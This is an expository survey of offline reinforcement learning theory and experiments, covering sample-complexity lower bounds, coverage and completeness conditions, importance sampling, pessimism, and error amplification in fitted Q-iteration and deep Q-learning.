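All these results depend on barring the algorithm from new interaction with the environment. If an algorithm can run policies and use the observed returns as regression targets, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Wang and colleagues point to an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues, who assume that every policy has a linear Q-function and that a simulator can start from any state and action. Their algorithm chooses a separate rule for each level, from last to first, as one of Kakade's methods does. At each level it estimates values from d anchor points, as Zanette and colleagues do, with coefficients between −1 and 1. But it computes the value at each anchor point by averaging the returns from simulations that follow the rules already chosen for later levels to the end.

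Those rules need not be optimal. Realizability for every policy guarantees that the expected returns are linear in the features, so completeness is unnecessary.

Combining the averages can still turn an error of e in each one into an error of d · e at another pair, because the absolute values of the coefficients may add up to d. But the estimates at the next level back come from fresh returns, so this error never becomes part of another target and can only lead to a poor choice of action at its own level. If each level's choice loses at most ε/H, the complete policy loses at most ε. A bootstrapped method that extrapolated in the same way could multiply the error by d at every level, or by d^H in total.

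In the hard instance for H = 20, one rollout from the starting state is enough, because the first action gives a reward of either 0.5 or 0. Least-squares value iteration, the version of backward regression that looks for the best policy, needs exponentially many samples from the offline data. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between this method and policy iteration with rollouts as an exponential separation.

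Recorded runs can replace new ones under stronger conditions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proved that complete recorded runs are enough if linear realizability holds for every policy and the concentrability coefficient is bounded. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a similar setting.

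## Whether better data or pessimism removes the problem

The data in Wang, Foster and Kakade's lower bound vary in every direction of the feature space, but no recorded transition starts from a special state, and the policy being evaluated never leaves those states. The concentrability coefficient is therefore infinite. Perhaps realizability would be enough if the data also included, in reasonable proportion, every state that a policy can reach.

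### Why coverage matters, and why completeness is fragile

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, had examined this combination a year earlier. They started from a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration with a Bellman-complete class of |F| functions and a concentrability coefficient of C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return if the number of recorded transitions is of order

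C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴).

For C = 16, a million functions, ε = δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this is about 4 billion transitions, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies the number by 16, so it grows polynomially with the horizon.

Chen and Jiang showed that this kind of guarantee needs some limit on C, even if the algorithm can choose its own data. In their example, every action leads to a new branch of a tree, and only the leaves give rewards. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 at every leaf except one, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million leaves, and finding the best one takes on the order of 240 million samples for ε = δ = 0.1. Realizability and completeness both hold, so the difficulty comes from the search rather than from amplified errors. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, but no dataset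 can give every leaf more than about a millionth of its samples, so C is at least a million for any dataset. Requiring C to be small therefore restricts the environment as well as the data.

Some very large problems allow a small coefficient C. Suppose an agent in a maze sees camera images, and each image depends only on the agent's current cell. Chen and Jiang proved that some mixture of policies then collects data with C no larger than the number of cells times the number of actions. With 50 cells and four actions, C is at most 200, however many different images there are.

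Completeness is harder to arrange because enlarging a function class can destroy it, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem. Chen and Jiang show that a class assigning one value to each group of states is complete exactly when, for every action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. In an example with three states and no rewards, A and C lead back to themselves and B leads to A. A class that gives all three states the same value is complete, but enlarging it so that A can differ from B and C, which still share a value, makes it incomplete because B leads to A and C does not. A designer who enlarges a class to improve its fit usually cannot check a condition like this.

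Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that concentrability and realizability are not enough without completeness, but could not prove it. Two common proof strategies fail. Many lower bounds use a family of problems whose size is exponential, but an algorithm that knows the family can build a complete class from its members' optimal Q-functions and their backups. The number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, which is about 14 for a million members. Using problems with few states also fails, because an algorithm can merge the states to which every candidate function assigns the same values and solve the smaller problem. A proof therefore needed many states and a family larger than exponential.

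### Choosing between two functions at a time

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, then found an algorithm that does not need completeness. It works with any finite class that contains the optimal Q-function:

1. Take two candidates, f and f′, and round their values to a fine grid.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded value under f and also under f′.
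3. Compute bootstrapped targets from f, average them within each group, and measure the root mean square distance between these averages and f.
4. Repeat this for every f′ and keep the largest distance as the score of f. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

Averaging within groups is one of Gordon's averagers, so a backup followed by this fit is a contraction with factor γ for any data distribution. If one of the two candidates is the optimal Q-function, the grouped class can represent it, apart from rounding, and it is then the only function that the backup and fit leave unchanged. Every wrong candidate therefore gets a high score when it is compared with the optimal Q-function, which gets a low score in all of its comparisons. Comparisons between two wrong candidates do not matter, because each already has a high score from its comparison with the optimal Q-function.

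On Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, the algorithm can choose the true values from data that make fitted value iteration diverge. Suppose the candidates are the true values (0, 0) and the wrong values (1, 2), with γ = 0.99 and equal data from both states. The two states fall into separate groups. The targets from (1, 2) are 1.98 in both states, a root mean square distance of 0.69 from that candidate. The targets from (0, 0) are zero, so the distance is zero and the algorithm chooses (0, 0).

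The algorithm needs stronger coverage than concentrability. No action may lead to any state with a probability greater than a constant times that state's share of the data, which is the condition Munos used in 2003 and is now usually called pushforward concentrability. Every action must also make up a minimum share of the data in every state. Let C be the product of the two constants. The required number of transitions is then of order

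C² · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸),

up to logarithmic factors. With the same numbers as before, this is about 10^18, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by 256. If the best candidate is wrong by up to ε_F, the loss also includes a term of about 14,400 · ε_F. These numbers are very large, but they grow polynomially.

The stronger condition is used because grouping creates a derived decision problem, in which a group's transitions are the average of its members' transitions. A policy may therefore reach states in the derived problem that it can never reach in the real one, as when Gordon's averagers create a route through a wall. If every transition satisfies the pushforward condition, so does any average of them. Ordinary concentrability is not guaranteed to carry over to the derived problem, since it concerns only the states that policies reach in the real one.

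Comparing all pairs of a million candidates takes a trillion comparisons, so Xie and Jiang consider the method impractical for training. They recommend using it to choose among value functions that other algorithms have produced. Ten candidates take about a hundred comparisons, and the guarantee requires only that one of them be close to the optimal Q-function.

### A discounted variant and a gap to online learning

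The 2020 lower bound assumes weaker coverage, so it does not contradict this result. In Xie and Jiang's ranking of the conditions, pushforward concentrability implies concentrability, which implies that the functions in the class differ about as much on the data as on the states policies visit. Feature coverage guarantees only the last of these conditions.

Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) adapted the lower bound to discounted problems and proved a stronger result, that under feature coverage and realizability, two states can be enough to make learning impossible even with unlimited data. Suppose state A leads to state B without a reward, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward r at every step. With γ = 0.99, the values of A and B are 99r and 100r. A feature that equals 0.99 in A and 1 in B represents these values exactly with a weight of 100r. If all the data come from A, the average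 squared feature is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But every weight w satisfies the Bellman equation at A, because 0.99w = 0 + 0.99 · w, so the data contain no information about r. In the fixed-horizon instance, rewards at the last level still provide faint information about the value, but a discounted problem has no last level.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compared offline learning with online learning, in which the agent can try out policies. He constructed pairs of hard problems in which the Q-function of every policy is φ · w in one problem and −φ · w in the other, so linear realizability holds for all policies. The gap between the number of samples needed offline and online can grow exponentially with the number of features.

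Neither result settled Chen and Jiang's conjecture. In Zanette's problems no dataset can have a bounded concentrability coefficient, so missing coverage may still explain the failure. The transitions are also deterministic, and in that case concentrability and realizability are sufficient. A simpler method then works, which is to choose the function with the smallest average squared difference between its values and its own bootstrapped targets. If transitions are random, this average also includes the variance of the next state's value. For example, when a state leads to values of +1 and −1 with equal probability and γ is close to one, the correct estimate of 0 has an average squared difference of about 1.

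### What fails with bounded concentrability

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved the conjecture using a construction with random transitions and a very large number of states. The agent makes one real decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden "planted" subset of the S₁ intermediate states. A planted state leads to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to Y, which gives nothing. No policy can reach the remaining intermediate states, which lead to Z or Y. The problem belongs to one of two families.

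| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of recorded transitions to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The data sample all intermediate states equally but include no transitions from Z, so they do not reveal Z's reward. Transitions from the start do not identify the family either, because a newly drawn planted state looks like any other intermediate state. Transitions from intermediate states have the same overall frequencies in both families, as the table shows. The families can be distinguished only through states that appear more than once, and such repetitions are rare with enough states. Two recorded transitions from a randomly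 chosen intermediate state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in the first family and 1/16 in the second.

The concentrability coefficient is at most 16, and two candidate functions are enough to represent the Q-function of every policy in every problem. Even so, an algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples to find a good policy, where S is the number of states. Because S can be arbitrarily large while every other quantity stays fixed, no number of samples that is polynomial in those other quantities can be sufficient. For a billion states, the bound is only about 1,000 samples, before a small constant factor.

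An agent that could interact with the environment could try action 2 fifty times, count how often it reached X, and identify the family correctly about 97% of the time. The offline problem would also be easy if the data left out the unreachable states, whose inclusion Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call over-coverage. Adding states to a dataset can therefore make it less useful.

Both stronger conditions fail here. Pushforward concentrability fails because the data omit Z, and completeness fails because a backup can combine values from one family with transitions from the other. Up to a common factor of 1/(1 − γ), such a backup gives γ/2 for planted states and γ/6 for the rest, so a complete class needs a separate function for every possible planted subset. If half of 100 intermediate states are planted, there are about 10^29 such subsets.

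This result holds even for three-step plans, so it does not depend on a long horizon. The information is missing because of the size of the state space, and keeping the amplification factor near one would not supply it.

The horizon does return in their second theorem, in which the data come from a mixture of distributions that policies actually produce. The construction replaces Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states, repeats this L times, and lets policies reach the final Z only with a probability of order 1/2^L. The data can then almost omit Z without violating concentrability. If C is an upper limit on the coefficient, the number of samples is at least of order

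min{S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))}.

At γ = 0.95, the last term is about a million. The middle term reaches the same size when C is 640.

### Whether complete recorded runs help

The second theorem concerns data made up of separate transitions from the first steps of a problem, but real datasets often consist of complete runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that policy evaluation can still be hard with complete runs. It constructs problems with two actions, two candidate functions and a concentrability coefficient of order H³, in which the number of complete runs any algorithm needs to estimate a policy's value to an accuracy of order 1/H grows exponentially with H.

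If the state space is so large that most states appear at most once in the data, an algorithm can't tell apart two kinds of state that have the same value under every candidate function, so it can at best treat them as one. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the concentrability coefficient after merging such states into groups, where each group's transitions are the average of its states' transitions, weighted by the data. They prove that this aggregated coefficient determines how many separate transitions are needed in the worst case. It is never larger than the pushforward coefficient used by Xie and Jiang, which explains why Xie and Jiang's algorithm works.

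In an example with three states per step, the aggregated coefficient grows exponentially but the ordinary one does not. The evaluated policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. The recorded policy takes the evaluated policy's action with probability 1/H² at each step. Otherwise it takes another action, which leads from state 1 or 2 to state 3 with probability 1/2 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 1/2.

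When states 1 and 2 are merged, the evaluated policy appears to stay in the group with a probability of at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) per step, because the data contain far more of state 1 than of state 2. For H = 40, it appears to still be there at the last step with a probability of at least 2.6%, although it actually leaves after two steps. The group's share of the data halves at every step, reaching about one part in a trillion at the last. The ratio of that probability to the data share is roughly 28 billion, while H³ is 64,000. Like the value error in Wang, Foster and Kakade's instance, this ratio approximately doubles with each step.

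In the basic construction, an algorithm given complete runs could find the answer by looking at two successive transitions together. Jia and colleagues prevent this by replacing each step with K copies. In all but the last copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged and action 2 draws a new state from the data distribution for that step. The recorded policy chooses between them at random, so the chance that it never draws a new state is 1/2^(K−1), or about one in a million for K = 21. A complete run then contains almost no more information than separate transitions. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its value does not change, and the ordinary coefficient at most doubles.

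Complete runs become useful again under a stronger representation condition, that the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári had shown this for finding a good policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the result to policy evaluation, provided that the algorithm knows the policy that collected the data. The number of runs is of order C⁵H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The same analysis reduces the number for finding a good policy by a factor of C · d, to order C³H⁷d³/ε². Neither number grows exponentially with the horizon, but both are far from practical. For C = 16, H = 20, d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 7 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^17 runs.

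Jia and colleagues assume realizability only for the evaluated policy and allow any function class, so the positive and negative results are compatible. *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) identifies a case between the known results that was still open, in which realizability holds for all policies and the data consist of complete runs that cover only one good policy. Its author suspects these assumptions are sufficient.

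### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids bootstrapping by estimating a policy's value from the observed returns of recorded runs. It multiplies each return by a weight that corrects for the difference between the evaluated policy and the behavior policy, which generated the runs. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the evaluated policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behavior policy's probability of it. The estimate is unbiased if the behavior policy could take any action that the evaluated policy might take. Importance sampling needs neither realizability nor completeness, because it fits no value function.

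The difficulty is the variance of the weights. Suppose there are two actions and the recorded policy chooses each with probability 1/2, while the evaluated policy takes action 1 with probability p. The weight for one step is 2p after action 1 and 2(1 − p) after action 2. It averages 1, but its square averages

½(2p)² + ½(2(1 − p))² = 2p² + 2(1 − p)².

The choices at different steps are independent, so the average squared weight of a whole run is this number raised to the power H.

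| Evaluated policy's chance of action 1 | Factor per step | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 4.4 | 19 | 380 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 140 | 20,000 | 390 million |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion |

If every run has a return of 1, the variance of the estimate from n runs is the number in the table minus 1, divided by n. For H = 20, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 105 million runs when p = 1 and about 120 when p = 0.6. Importance sampling replaces geometric growth of the value error with geometric growth of the variance, at a rate that depends on how much the policies differ. As with the amplification factor, a factor of 1 + 1/H per step is harmless. Importance sampling cannot be used in Wang, Foster and Kakade's second instance, because the recorded policy never takes the action that matters in the special state.

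Another kind of weighting avoids the product by multiplying each recorded reward by the ratio between how often the two policies visit that state and action at that step. If the actions in the example have no effect on the next state, this ratio is at most 2 at every step, however long the plan. But the ratios are usually unknown, and estimating them requires a second function class that can represent them. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this class may have to be extremely large without prior knowledge, as it would be in their own construction. Van der Laan and Kallus's reweighting method depends on a similar estimate.

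### Pessimism

An offline algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose the dataset contains action A 10,000 times with an average return of 0.5, and action B four times with an average of 0.8. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.01 and 0.5. The greedy algorithm chooses B, although B's average is mostly noise. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before it compares the actions. With a penalty of two standard errors, the estimates become 0.48 and −0.2, and the algorithm chooses A.

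Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, applied this idea to backward regression. At each step of the plan, their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the fitted backup and uses the result as the next target. If the penalty at each state and action is at least as large as the error in the fitted backup, the pessimistic estimate never exceeds the true backup of the next step's estimate and falls below it by at most twice the penalty. Adding up these gaps shows that the learned policy falls short of an optimal policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path.

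This bound depends only on the penalties along the optimal policy's path. Those penalties are small if the data cover the path well, and large penalties elsewhere don't affect the bound. The guarantee holds for every dataset, and *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021) describes the method as needing no coverage assumption. But the guarantee ensures a good policy only if the data cover one.

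The method still needs a representation condition. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the method is optimal, up to factors of the dimension and the horizon, for linear Markov decision processes. Rewards and transition probabilities in these problems are linear in the features, so the backup of any function is also linear and completeness holds. Without completeness, a penalty based on the features can miss the error. In Wang, Foster and Kakade's instance, data covering every feature direction would keep the penalty in the special state small, even though the fitted backup there is wrong. If the agent can take a fixed reward of 0.5 instead of entering that instance, an algorithm cautious enough to take it loses 0.5 whenever entering is worth 1.

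*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that when the data cover only one good policy, even completeness and realizability of the optimal Q-function do not guarantee efficient learning with general function classes. Golowich and Moitra had shown that these conditions are enough for linear classes. Learning with a general class is also efficient if the class contains the Q-functions of other policies as well as the optimal one.

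### Assumptions and guarantees

The sample sizes below omit constants and logarithmic factors other than ln |F|. "Good policy" means the data need to cover only one near-optimal policy.

| Result | Representation | Data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear Q-function for every policy | Full feature coverage | At least (d/2)^H |
| Amortila, Jiang and Xie | Linear optimal Q-function, discounted | Feature coverage | No finite number is enough |
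| Chen and Jiang | Bellman completeness | Concentrability | C · ln \|F\| / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) |
| Xie and Jiang | Optimal Q-function in the class | Pushforward concentrability | C² · ln \|F\| / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) |
| Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Q-function of every policy in the class | Concentrability of at most 16 | At least S^(1/3) |
| Jia and colleagues | Evaluated policy's Q-function in the class | Complete runs, concentrability of order H³ | Exponential in H |
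| *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* | Linear Q-function for every policy | Complete runs from a known policy, concentrability | C⁵H⁷d³/ε² |
| Importance sampling | None | Complete runs from a known policy that tries every relevant action | Can be exponential in H |
| Jin, Yang and Wang | Linear rewards and transitions | Good policy | Polynomial |
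| *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* | Completeness and optimal Q-function, general class | Good policy | No polynomial number is enough |

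## The 2021 experiments with pre-trained features

*Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) looked for error amplification in six standard control tasks, whereas the lower bounds rely on problems designed to be hard. Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade worked on both this paper and the 2020 lower bound. In computer vision and language processing, features from a pre-trained network often work well on new data. The researchers therefore used features from networks trained on the same tasks, hoping these would also work when the data distribution changed.

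### The error formula for discounted problems

Wang and colleagues first adapted the 2020 error formula to discounted problems. They analysed fitted Q-iteration (FQI) for a fixed target policy, with linear features and the same N recorded transitions in every round. Let Φ be the matrix of recorded features and Φ′ the matrix of features at the next states, each paired with the target policy's action. With a small penalty λ on large weights, define

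L = (ΦᵀΦ/N + λI)⁻¹ ΦᵀΦ′/N.

If θ* contains the true weights and θ_K the weights after K rounds, then

θ_K − θ* = (γL)^K (θ_0 − θ*) + Σ (γL)^k u,

where k runs from 0 to K − 1 and u is the new error from noise and the penalty. Unlike the fixed-horizon formula, this one contains an initial error. FQI usually starts from zero weights, so the initial error is as large as the true weights, and it can grow even if the data contain no noise.

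Policy completeness again prevents error growth, and so does a small distribution shift. Let C be the shift constant from the 2020 analysis, which here is the same in every round. One round multiplies the squared error on the data by at most γ²C, so the error cannot grow if C is below 1/γ². This limit is about 1.11 at γ = 0.95 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99. Over 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 (one effective horizon), the bound on error growth depends on C as follows:

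| Shift constant C | Largest possible growth over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 230 million |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem with equal data, C is 1.6, so the condition guarantees stability for γ below 0.79, but the iteration is stable up to 0.83.

Wang and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation. They drew 100 random features for each of 100 or 200 transitions, drew the features of the next states independently, and set the rewards so that the true value function was exactly linear. They ran FQI for 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. For both sample sizes, the error grew exponentially, though much more slowly with 200 transitions, and it closely followed the size of the matrix powers.

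The simulation is weaker evidence about how common amplification is. With 100 transitions, the features barely cover some directions, and the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is typically about 0.0001, compared with an average of 1. Because the current and next features are independent, their average product would approach zero with many more transitions, and the growth would disappear.

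### The six control tasks

The main experiments used two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), and four simulated robots that learn to move: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train an agent online, with a deep Q-network for the two simple tasks and TD3 for the robots. TD3 trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate Q. The final policy becomes the target policy, and the last hidden layer of the value network supplies the features.
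2. Collect one million samples from the target policy. Then add 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random actions, or one million from one of four weaker policies saved during training.
3. Estimate the target policy's value from the combined data, using either FQI or least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves for the weights directly.

This design favours the offline methods. The trained network's value estimate is exactly linear in the features, so realizability should hold approximately. At least a third of every dataset comes from the target policy. Wang and colleagues also chose the best of five values of λ by comparing the estimates with the true values, which is impossible without access to the environment. They measured the root mean square error at 100 states from the target policy's runs and averaged it over five repetitions of the whole procedure.

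Adding random data increased the error of LSTD on all four robots.

| Task | Average true value | Error with target data only | With 0.5 million random samples | With 1 million | With 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.03 | 48.05 | 57.90 | 72.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.86 | 27.54 | 30.14 | 36.66 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.18 | 9.38 | 13.18 | 16.86 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.88 | 32.73 | 45.61 | 67.78 |

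Adding two million random samples made LSTD less accurate but did not make it fail. The error on Hopper grew nearly eightfold, but only to about 5% of the average value. On Walker2d it rose from 4% to 20%. The increase on HalfCheetah was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

FQI sometimes failed completely. Its error generally increased as random data were added, and in some cases it grew exponentially from round to round with data from a weaker policy. Random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs, produced the same general pattern, so the problem is not specific to neural network features.

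The estimates also varied widely when Wang and colleagues reran FQI on random tenths of the data with the same policy and features, and adding data generally increased the variation. The choice of λ had a large effect once the dataset included random runs.

### Comparing two policies

An inaccurate value estimate can still be useful if it shows which of two policies is better. Wang and colleagues therefore compared FQI's error for the target policy with the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker policy that supplied the extra data. Each cell below lists the error first, then the difference. Policy 1 has the highest undiscounted reward of the weaker policies, and policy 4 has the lowest.

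| Task | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | >1,000 / 26.2 | >1,000 / 35.1 | >1,000 / 145.8 | >1,000 / 146.2 |
| CartPole | 6.6 / 4.2 | >1,000 / 7.0 | 9.2 / 8.1 | 15.1 / 12.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.5 / 118.3 | 36.5 / 166.3 | 36.8 / 346.1 | 86.3 / 482.8 |
| Hopper | 36.2 / −4.8 | 35.5 / −4.4 | 165.1 / 6.0 | >1,000 / 17.4 |
| MountainCar | 1.5 / 0.7 | 2.2 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 2.6 | >1,000 / 4.0 |
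| Walker2d | 121.4 / 5.3 | >1,000 / 34.5 | 43.5 / 35.3 | >1,000 / 107.9 |

The error is larger than the difference in 19 of the 24 cases, and it exceeds 1,000 in nine. In CartPole, an error of 1,000 is ten times the highest value any policy can have, because the agent earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, which limits the value to 100. HalfCheetah is the only environment where the difference is always at least three times the error.

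Some of the other failures are less informative. Two of Hopper's weaker policies were slightly better than the target once rewards were discounted, so even an accurate method could not have ranked the target above them. The test also compares errors at individual states with a difference between averages. Errors of opposite sign could cancel when averaged, so an error larger than the difference does not always lead to the wrong ranking.

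The error does not rise steadily as the added policy gets worse. On Walker2d, it exceeds 1,000 with data from policy 2 but is only 43.5 with data from policy 3. This fits the formula, in which error growth depends on how the current and next features are related in the data, regardless of the quality of the policy that collected the data.

### Why adding data can hurt

Adding random runs leaves all the original samples in the dataset, and the test states come from the target policy's own runs. In ordinary regression with a well-chosen class of functions, the extra samples should therefore do little harm.

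With bootstrapping, each new transition also requires a value estimate at its next state. If the data come only from the target policy, the next state-action pairs have nearly the same distribution as the recorded ones, so C is close to 1. A random run leads to unfamiliar states, where the backup uses the estimated value of the target policy's action. This estimate is an extrapolation if the original data lack the state and the random data lack the action. Because all states share the same weights, a bad target from a random run also changes the estimates for familiar states.

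In the two-state problem, adding samples from a state the policy rarely visits also increases error amplification. Suppose one million samples come from state 2, where the policy spends nearly all its time. At γ = 0.99, the amplification factor is 0.99. Adding 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from state 1 raises the factor to 1.10, 1.19 or 1.32, respectively.

LSTD avoids repeated rounds, but its error is (I − γL)⁻¹u, which is large if γL has an eigenvalue close to one. Changing the mix of data can make LSTD less accurate by moving an eigenvalue towards one.

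### What the experiments leave open

Wang and colleagues tested only policy evaluation with fixed features. They left out methods that keep a learned policy close to the data, because the target policy in an evaluation task is already fixed. They also did not study learning features together with the values. They stressed that their findings do not mean offline reinforcement learning is impossible. The networks had only three hidden layers, and the results cover methods and tasks in common use in 2021.

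FQI and LSTD fail in these experiments even though the data contain enough information to evaluate the target policy. At least a third of the samples come from that policy, so the correct importance weights would never exceed about three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling would work well here, so the results do not reproduce the 2020 lower bound, which applies to every algorithm. They do show that two standard algorithms can amplify errors on tasks that nobody designed to cause this.

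The experiments also raise doubts about benchmarks. Researchers often build offline datasets from the training runs of an online agent, so the data may include many samples close to the policy under test. They also often tune settings by running the learned policy in the environment. Both practices can hide how unstable an offline method would be in real use.

### Extrapolation error and staying close to the data

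Deep learning researchers had already seen similar failures when training policies. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term extrapolation error for a value network assigning unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. They named three causes: the data may contain nothing similar to the action the policy would take, the recorded transitions may misrepresent the true probabilities, or the regression may give too little weight to the pairs the policy visits.

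They trained agents on Hopper with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, in three offline settings:

- **Final buffer:** the agent learned from all one million transitions that another agent had collected during training, with a lot of random exploration.
- **Concurrent:** two agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- **Imitation:** the agent learned from one million transitions collected by an expert.

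The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in every setting, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same dataset. The acting agent's estimates stayed stable because when it overestimated an action, it was likely to try that action and receive data that corrected the estimate. The offline agent could repeat its mistakes without ever testing them. With expert data, it soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, because it overestimated their value.

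For a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact recursion. Let p be the true transition probabilities, p_B the frequencies in the data, and Q_B the value function computed from the data. The error at (s, a) under a policy π is

e(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] · [r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′) e(s′, π(s′)),

where both sums run over the next states s′. The factor on the later error is only γ, so a table does not amplify it. The first sum can still add a large new error at every step if the data misrepresent the transitions.

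Their remedy was to choose only actions that resemble those in the data. In the tabular version, each backup maximizes only over the actions recorded in the next state. If transitions are deterministic and every recorded non-terminal next state also has a recorded action, the method finds the best policy that stays within the data, which is at least as good as the policy that collected the data.

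Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) extends this idea to continuous actions. One network learns to generate candidate actions similar to the recorded ones, another adjusts them slightly, and a pair of Q-networks selects among them. When the two Q-networks' estimates differ, the target gives more weight to the lower one, which discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states. BCQ behaves like behaviour cloning when it uses one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments increase.

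In all the reported tasks, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates remained stable. In one test, the data consisted of 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert. On clean expert data, behaviour cloning did best.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results for several Atari games. With data from a single policy, existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and a deep Q-network trained online. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best, and the strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates. But staying close to the data does not solve the evaluation problem of 2021, because an algorithm that must evaluate a policy that leaves the data cannot substitute one that stays within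 it.

### How often deep Q-learning diverges

Online deep Q-learning combines all three ingredients of the deadly triad, yet it had learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often its estimates diverge, van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called an estimate beyond this limit soft divergence.

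No run produced unbounded values, but 61% of the runs with basic Q-learning showed soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to a plausible range. The rate of soft divergence depended strongly on the settings.

| Change to basic Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| A larger network instead of a small one | 53% | 67% |
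| Strongly favouring transitions with large errors instead of sampling evenly | 52% | 77% |

Two common changes also helped. One is a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped estimates, so an update cannot immediately change its own target. The other is double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation by selecting the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. With both changes, the rate was about 10%. A target network alone slows the divergence in the two-state problem but does not prevent it.

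Larger networks diverged more often with basic Q-learning, although they achieved the best scores. The researchers had expected them to be more stable, because a very flexible function should behave more like a table. Agents that showed soft divergence generally played poorly, but some played well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

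These results are compatible with the 2021 experiments. The Atari agents kept collecting data with policies close to the ones they were learning, and their features changed during training. Changing features can help. In the two-state problem, for example, if the features include an additional adjustable constant, the estimates first grow and then converge to the true values. When the data and features are both fixed, neither can correct the estimates.

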